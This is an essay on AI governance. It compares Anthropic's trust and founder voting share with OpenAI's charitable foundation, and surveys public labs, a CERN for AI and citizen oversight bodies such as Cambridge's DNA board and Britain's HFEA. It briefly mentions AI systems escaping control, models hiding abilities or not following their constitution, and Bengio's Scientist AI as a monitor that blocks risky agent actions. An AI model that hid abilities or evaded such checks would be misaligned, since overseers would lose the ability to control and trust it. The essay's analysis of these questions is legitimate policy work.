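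Just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Public shareholders therefore cannot elect any director unless the founders agree. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

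When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. If he is right, this structure protects the trust from Wall Street investors much better than from the founders and employees, whom it is most likely to have to restrain. Anthropic's employees own a great deal of stock, and they might side with the founders, as most OpenAI employees sided with Sam Altman against the nonprofit's board in 2023.

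| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | Its own board | Its own trustees |
| Company directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% | None |
| Power over a model's release | Its safety committee can halt one | Indirect, through the directors |
| Who can enforce its duties | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The company and long-standing shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

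The difference over releases may matter most in an emergency. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who wrote about a FINRA for AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no rule in Anthropic's prospectus explicitly giving the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees could replace directors who let Amodei release such a model, but by then customers might have been using it for weeks. Anthropic could easily fix this by giving a committee of the trust's directors the same right to halt a release that OpenAI's committee has.

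### What a charitable duty protects

Supporters of these structures argue that somebody with real power over the company should owe loyalty to the public. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told the Associated Press that when Musk offered to buy Twitter, the price was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. A charity's directors have a stronger duty, because its assets must serve its purpose and nobody may simply take them for private gain.

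OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence for this argument. The company's management and investors wanted to end the non-profit's control, and two state attorneys general stopped them. Google and Meta have no charity in their structure, so an attorney general who thought either company was neglecting humanity's interests would have no similar claim.

A public benefit corporation without a charity above it provides much less oversight. Its directors decide how to weigh profits against the public good, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue in a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". Shareholders would bear that cost, and they would also be the only people with the right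 to sue.

The first weakness of charitable control is that the boards choose their own successors. This protects the mission from a hostile investor, but it also prevents outsiders from replacing directors who have grown too close to the company. All but two of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, said of this overlap. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers.

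The Foundation's wealth also gives it a conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September. If halting a major release reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, roughly ten times the minimum it planned to give away in its first year of large grants. A conscientious director might hesitate to halt a release because that money could otherwise pay for medical research. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, though their company still needs to keep its employees and its investors' confidence.

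Enforcement is the third weakness. Jennings and Bonta are elected, which gives this system some democratic accountability, but they answer only to voters in two states with about 12% of the American population. They also have other interests to protect. The first commitment in Bonta's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble praises the jobs it creates there. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that the company could still be "calling the shots" in several ways (San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*).

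Attorneys general also employ few people who can judge an AI system. Bonta may hire consultants at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes to OpenAI's control, mission or location. To find out whether the company had ignored a warning about a dangerous model, his office would have to rely on its regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders or start a formal investigation. Congress could go further by having a technical agency enforce the safety duty and extending that duty to every frontier developer, whatever its corporate form.

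### Bengio's network of public laboratories

In "AI and Catastrophic Risk", published in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democratic countries do some of the most dangerous AI research. Governments would fund the laboratories, which would be independent of companies and of any single government. The laboratories would study how to build safe AI and how to defend people against AI systems that had escaped control.

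Bengio wanted several laboratories partly so that if one built a dangerous system or fell under the control of an ambitious politician, the others could respond. He also thought that solving the technical problem would not be enough, because an AI that faithfully obeyed its owner could help that owner seize power. The public therefore needed institutions to keep any one person, company or state from controlling such a system.

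A public laboratory would have no shareholders, and its budget would not depend on releasing a product, which answers an objection that OpenAI's structure cannot. But a government that funds a laboratory can threaten its budget, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Several laboratories doing advanced research could leak more secrets than one, and they might speed up the AI race if companies copied their discoveries.

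In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One use would be to check the actions of AI agents. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

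LawZero has no shareholders, but it is not the public institution that Bengio described in 2023. Private donors fund it, and voters don't choose its board. The guard would also have to predict the effects of the agent's plans, which probably requires a model close to the frontier. Training one could cost far more than LawZero has raised.

### A CERN for AI

Advocates of a larger public effort often take CERN as their model. European governments founded this physics laboratory near Geneva in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. It now has 25 member states, which contribute according to national income. Each has one vote on the council that sets the budget and appoints the director. Elected governments therefore oversee CERN through their delegates, though few voters know who those delegates are.

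The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan for a European version in 2025. It estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, much of it for computing. The European Commission has also used the comparison, but its pilot, a network for AI in science called RAISE, launched that November with €107 million.

CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Those rules suit particle physics, but an AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous findings secret, and outsiders would again struggle to check its work. CERN also had no commercial rivals. Physicists went there because it had the best machines, whereas AI researchers can already find more computing power and much higher pay at a company.

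The gap in money is enormous:

| Organisation or plan | Funding |
|---|---|
| LawZero | About $30 million at its launch |
| RAISE | €107 million for its pilot |
| CERN | About 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year |
| The Brussels plan for a CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Anthropic | About $117 billion from its November 2026 share sale |

Anthropic's figure is the amount it expected to keep after fees and expenses, including proceeds from a simultaneous private sale to its suppliers (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That amount would fund CERN for roughly 70 years. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, more than 25,000 times what LawZero started with. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the commitments run over many years and cover computing for customers as well as research. Still, the most ambitious public plan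 on the list would have less than half as much to spend over three years as Anthropic raised in one sale.

A public laboratory therefore has little chance of beating the companies by building larger models. It would do better to focus on work the companies have less reason to fund, such as tests that show when a model is hiding an ability, or safeguards like Bengio's. Governments could make this work much cheaper by requiring developers to give the laboratory access to their best models.

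OpenAI must already supply the OpenAI Foundation with models, research and staff on request. One percent of the Foundation's stake in the company is worth about $2 billion, enough to fund more than 60 organisations the size of LawZero at its launch. The Foundation could set up a laboratory without waiting for a treaty or an act of Congress, although its own board would choose who ran the laboratory and what it studied.

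## Lay citizens in the oversight of science and AI

Directors, officials or specialists would run nearly all the AI bodies described so far, including the publicly governed laboratories. But some scholars and campaigners want people without technical training to help decide how companies build and use AI. Biology has two precedents for this. In 1976 a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed genetic research there, and since 1991 a British regulator with a lay majority has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research.

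### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

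According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg settled the invitation list for the Asilomar meeting himself, and nearly everyone on it was a molecular biologist. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the participants never formally discussed it. On the last morning, they agreed, with only four or five votes against, that work should resume with safeguards matched to the hazard. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, adopted their statement as interim rules.

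The scientists at Asilomar worked quickly because they understood the experiments. They also wanted to resume them, and they defined the danger narrowly, as a laboratory accident. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed, was absent. The NIH's rules also had a large gap, since they did not bind companies that took no federal money.

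### Nine residents of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that needed P3 containment, the second-strictest of four levels. Several of its own biologists objected. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations (transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*). In July the city council voted 5 to 4 to suspend P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board.

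The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided on the question, and against a mix of supporters and opponents because it would become a "debating society" (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). His nine appointees included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a community activist, a structural engineer and two former city councillors, one of whom had also been mayor.

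Some of the board's members had experience of technical work. One was an infectious disease doctor, another was a public health nurse, and the city's health commissioner was the first chairman. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied environmental policy at Tufts University, was sympathetic to the critics. But none had done biological research, Cambridge Day reports. The city let the board hire scientific consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees (City of Cambridge, 1976).

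The board met twice a week for four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH's rules and some extra ones. Researchers would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survived outside a laboratory. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*).

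The council turned the advice into law on 7 February by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci voted for it only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments and required laboratories to monitor their workers' health. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

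The residents reached much the same technical conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. Their main contribution was to help turn guidelines for grant recipients into enforceable rules for every laboratory in the city. Both groups also overlooked deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had ignored it.

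The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay to research at seven months. Harvard lost little of that time because its new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had one. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city now prohibited work that the NIH allowed. Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis, so some of the precautions were probably unnecessary. The board could not have known that in 1976, when the scientists themselves disagreed.

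The system almost disappeared once public attention moved on. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that by 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to function, and that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The mistake emerged in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen then helped the city write new rules, and accepted inspections and fees in return for predictability. Neighbouring towns had no rules, and residents of one of them soon drove another company away.

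Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge, where 130 companies now hold permits. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules deserve only part of the credit, but they clearly did not drive the industry out.

### Britain's fertility regulator

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

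The committee's 1984 report proposed letting scientists study human embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argued that it was not yet a distinct individual. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos. The limit was a compromise between moral views that evidence could not reconcile, and counting days also made it easy to check.

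Parliament adopted the limit in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Anyone who keeps an embryo in a laboratory for longer can go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone who creates or uses one outside the body without a licence, for up to two. The act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. Jonathan Montgomery, a legal scholar, called the act English law's first attempt at a comprehensive framework for making medical science "democratically accountable" (Montgomery, *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*).

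The chair and deputy chair of the HFEA cannot be doctors or people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from those groups, so lay people hold the majority but always serve with specialists. Julia Chain, who became chair in 2021, had managed a law firm (HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*).

The health secretary appoints the HFEA's members and answers for it in Parliament, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. Most of its income comes from fees that clinics must pay. Its inspectors can enter licensed premises and read records, and it can suspend or withdraw a licence. A clinic cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, whereas an American hospital can switch to a more lenient accreditor. The HFEA also has specialist staff, which the Cambridge board did not, so its lay members can focus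 on whether an activity is acceptable and whether the evidence supports it.

### Three people's DNA

The best example of how this works is the decision on mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. To prevent these diseases, doctors can move the main genetic material from the mother's egg, or from a newly fertilised egg, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has a very small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter could pass on to her own children.

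British law did not allow the treatment, but in 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to permit it later with the approval of both houses. The government asked the HFEA to organise a scientific review, and an expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but wanted more experiments before anyone used them in a clinic.

The HFEA consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings, a patient group and an online questionnaire. In March 2013 it told ministers it had found broad support for allowing the treatment under strict regulation. But when the health department asked for comments on draft rules a year later, more of the roughly 1,850 responses opposed the rules than supported them.

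Opponents accused the government of ignoring the public. The criticism is partly fair, because an official who consults in five ways can emphasise the most convenient result. But because anyone could answer the department's questionnaire, and campaigns encouraged people to, the survey and the workshops were better evidence of what most people thought, particularly after learning about the treatment.

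Elected politicians made the final decision. In February 2015 the House of Commons, whose members were free to vote as they wished, approved the rules by 382 to 128. The House of Lords then approved them by 280 to 48. After another scientific review, the HFEA allowed cautious use in December 2016. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and must approve each patient separately. By July 2025, doctors there had reported the births of eight children.

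The process took almost six years from the first expert report to the first licence, which would be far too slow for approving an AI model. But the treatment raised a new moral question that Parliament needed to settle only once. The HFEA could then apply Parliament's decision to individual patients without another vote.

### Complaints about the authority

Some doctors have accused the HFEA of being bureaucratic. Robert Winston, an IVF pioneer, called for it to be abolished. In 2010 the government planned to divide its work among other regulators, but it dropped the plan in 2013 after most people it consulted objected.

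A more serious failure concerned the forms that make a patient's partner the legal parent of a child born from donated sperm. After a court case exposed mistakes at one clinic, the HFEA told all clinics to check their records. Nearly half of them found problems, although inspectors had visited these clinics for years. In 2015 Sir James Munby, England's senior family judge, wrote that incompetence on this scale raised questions about either the HFEA's regulation or its powers. A lay majority does not guarantee good inspection, and neither did the expertise of nuclear inspectors at Davis-Besse.

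The HFEA's powers have also become outdated. Clinics sell patients optional extra treatments with little evidence that they work, and the HFEA can publish ratings of them but cannot control their prices. In 2016 scientists grew embryos for almost 14 days for the first time, so the 14-day legal limit, which had barely affected them before, began to restrict research. The HFEA proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but only Parliament can change the law. This is another example of the pacing problem, though it took more than 30 years to appear. A limit on what an AI model may do would probably need revising much sooner.

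### Lotteries for AI

Most proposals for lay oversight of AI would choose members by lottery, whereas officials chose the Cambridge board and still choose the HFEA's members. Organisers of a citizens' assembly select its members at random, usually with quotas for age, sex, education and region, so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations.

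*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the campaigning non-profit One Project, sets out the most ambitious plan, a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens chosen by lottery would decide which risks are unacceptable and what AI should be for, and a technical body would turn their decisions into standards. The assembly would have no police or courts, so it would rely on governments to enforce its decisions through chip controls, existing laws and public shareholdings in AI companies.

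No government has agreed to obey such an assembly. One Project argues that the assembly would not need China, because democracies control the supply of advanced chips. They could use that control to restrain companies in their own countries, but rules that left out China, one of the two leading AI powers, would not end the race One Project wants to stop. The United States would also have to accept limits set by an assembly made up mostly of foreigners.

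Kevin Frazier's plan is smaller and could start in one country. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. A constitution here is the document of values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, research groups, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures.

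A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three approved constitutions. Other companies could ignore the council. Frazier expects few companies to give up government business, and thinks private customers might come to prefer the approved constitutions. This is a clever way to give citizens some power without a new regulator. It would do less about catastrophic risk, because a developer could still use a dangerous model internally, and a model trained on a good constitution may not follow it.

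Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for comparing such schemes. Their "Democracy Levels" measure how much power an organisation has handed over:

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Advises when the organisation asks, on a question the organisation chooses |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation rejects it under rules set in advance |
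| 3 | Makes decisions that the organisation cannot veto |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically, for example whenever a company plans to release a new model |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

A higher level on the scale is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly informed or unrepresentative group could produce bad decisions, so they also assess how well a process works. Two of them worked at Meta and several others at organisations that promote or run public deliberation, so they have an interest in its spread. The scale is still useful for identifying companies that invite public comment and call it democracy.

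### The companies' own experiments

In 2023, Anthropic ran one of the best-known experiments with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic merged similar statements and trained a small research model on the resulting list. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own constitution and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at Level 1 because the company had not promised to adopt the results.

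Meta has held "community forums" with Stanford University. One in 2023 brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. These forums are also at Level 1. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence its models' behaviour, but none of the results bound the company.

Meta's Oversight Board gives outsiders binding power over whether individual posts stay on Facebook or Instagram, a power that Ovadya and colleagues rate at Level 4. The board's broader policy advice does not bind Meta. The board was not designed to represent users, and Frazier describes its members as elite lawyers, former policymakers and representatives of major civil society groups.

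Facebook also once promised to obey its users' votes if at least 30% took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, most of them against changes that included an end to such votes. That was less than 0.1% of users, so Facebook went ahead with the changes. A company that sets an unreachable turnout threshold gives up very little power. Choosing participants by lottery avoids the problem of turnout because a few hundred people can represent millions, provided those who agree to take part are representative of the population.

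### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

People learn from structured discussion. In 1994, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together 301 British voters to discuss crime for a weekend. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. One Project cites a review of 100 studies that found gains in political knowledge and in the quality of people's reasoning.

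Opinions change too. In 2019 Fishkin's team gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive questions. Support among Republicans for cutting refugee numbers fell from 66% to 34%, while Democrats became much less enthusiastic about some expensive social programmes. This shows that people are willing to reconsider, though their new opinions aren't necessarily better.

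It is hard to make a citizens' assembly representative. In *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues reported that usually only 2% to 5% of the people invited agree to take part. Quotas can correct for age or education, but volunteers may still be more trusting or more interested in the subject than the wider public. The organisers of a British climate assembly in 2020 partly addressed this by also matching members to the public's level of concern about climate change. An AI assembly could do the same with attitudes to AI.

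Governments often appear to follow the advice of lay citizens. In a 2020 report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found information on the outcomes of 55 public deliberations. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases, and none in six. These figures are probably too favourable, because an authority that ignores its citizens has little reason to keep track of the outcome. Many of the cases also involved local questions such as planning, where no powerful industry stood to lose.

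Ireland is the standard example of a successful citizens' assembly. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades, but they put the ban to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove it.

France's climate convention went much worse. In 2019 President Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly, and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 they made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and ministers and Parliament weakened or dropped many others. Reporterre, an environmental news site, calculated that the government had adopted only 10% unchanged by March 2021. The members gave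 the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Nothing obliged Macron or Parliament to follow the recommendations, although One Project describes them as binding.

The difference may be partly due to the questions the assemblies were asked. The Irish assembly produced advice that politicians could put to voters in a single referendum. The French members proposed dozens of measures that affected airlines, carmakers and farmers, who could lobby against each one separately. An assembly on AI would probably have more influence if it answered one or two specific questions, such as how much catastrophic risk justifies stopping a release.

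### Speed, secrecy and the organisers

One Project says that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. That may be possible, but the French convention took almost nine months and the Cambridge board more than four. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones, including AI tools that help large groups find common ground. Even so, no assembly could review every new model.

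The FRONTIER Act would require weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and that judgment depends on values as much as technology. Citizens could recommend a general limit on the risk, Congress could adopt it, and assessors could apply it to each model. The limit would need review only every year or two.

Secrecy is a harder problem. One Project compares its assembly to Congress, which sets military policy without approving each mission. The comparison works for broad rules, but citizens judging whether a limit on biological risk is too strict may need evidence that would help a terrorist. Developers will also want to protect commercial secrets. Evaluators with full access could describe the danger without revealing the method, and a few assembly members with security clearance could check that description. Citizens would still have to take some things on trust, as most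 members of Congress do.

The strongest objection to citizens' assemblies may be the organisers' influence. Whoever runs an assembly chooses the question, the experts and the briefing papers, and can steer people who know little about the subject. Meta, for example, asks the public how a chatbot should behave but doesn't let them vote on whether to release it. Frazier proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre help prepare his council's training materials and analyse the constitutions, but the centre is itself open to political pressure.

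Opponents can reduce this influence by helping with the preparations. At Fishkin's events, advisory groups with competing views check the briefing papers. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses and hire their own advisers, as the Cambridge board could.

Polls suggest that Americans would welcome a role in overseeing AI. One Project cites a survey in which 66% supported citizen panels to help set the rules. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but neither result helps Congress decide who should run a panel.

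A revived Office of Technology Assessment would be a reasonable choice, because neither party could control its board alone. Denmark had a similar body, the Board of Technology, which advised parliament from the 1980s. It held conferences at which panels of lay people questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. Other countries copied the method, but the Danish government withdrew the board's funding in 2011.
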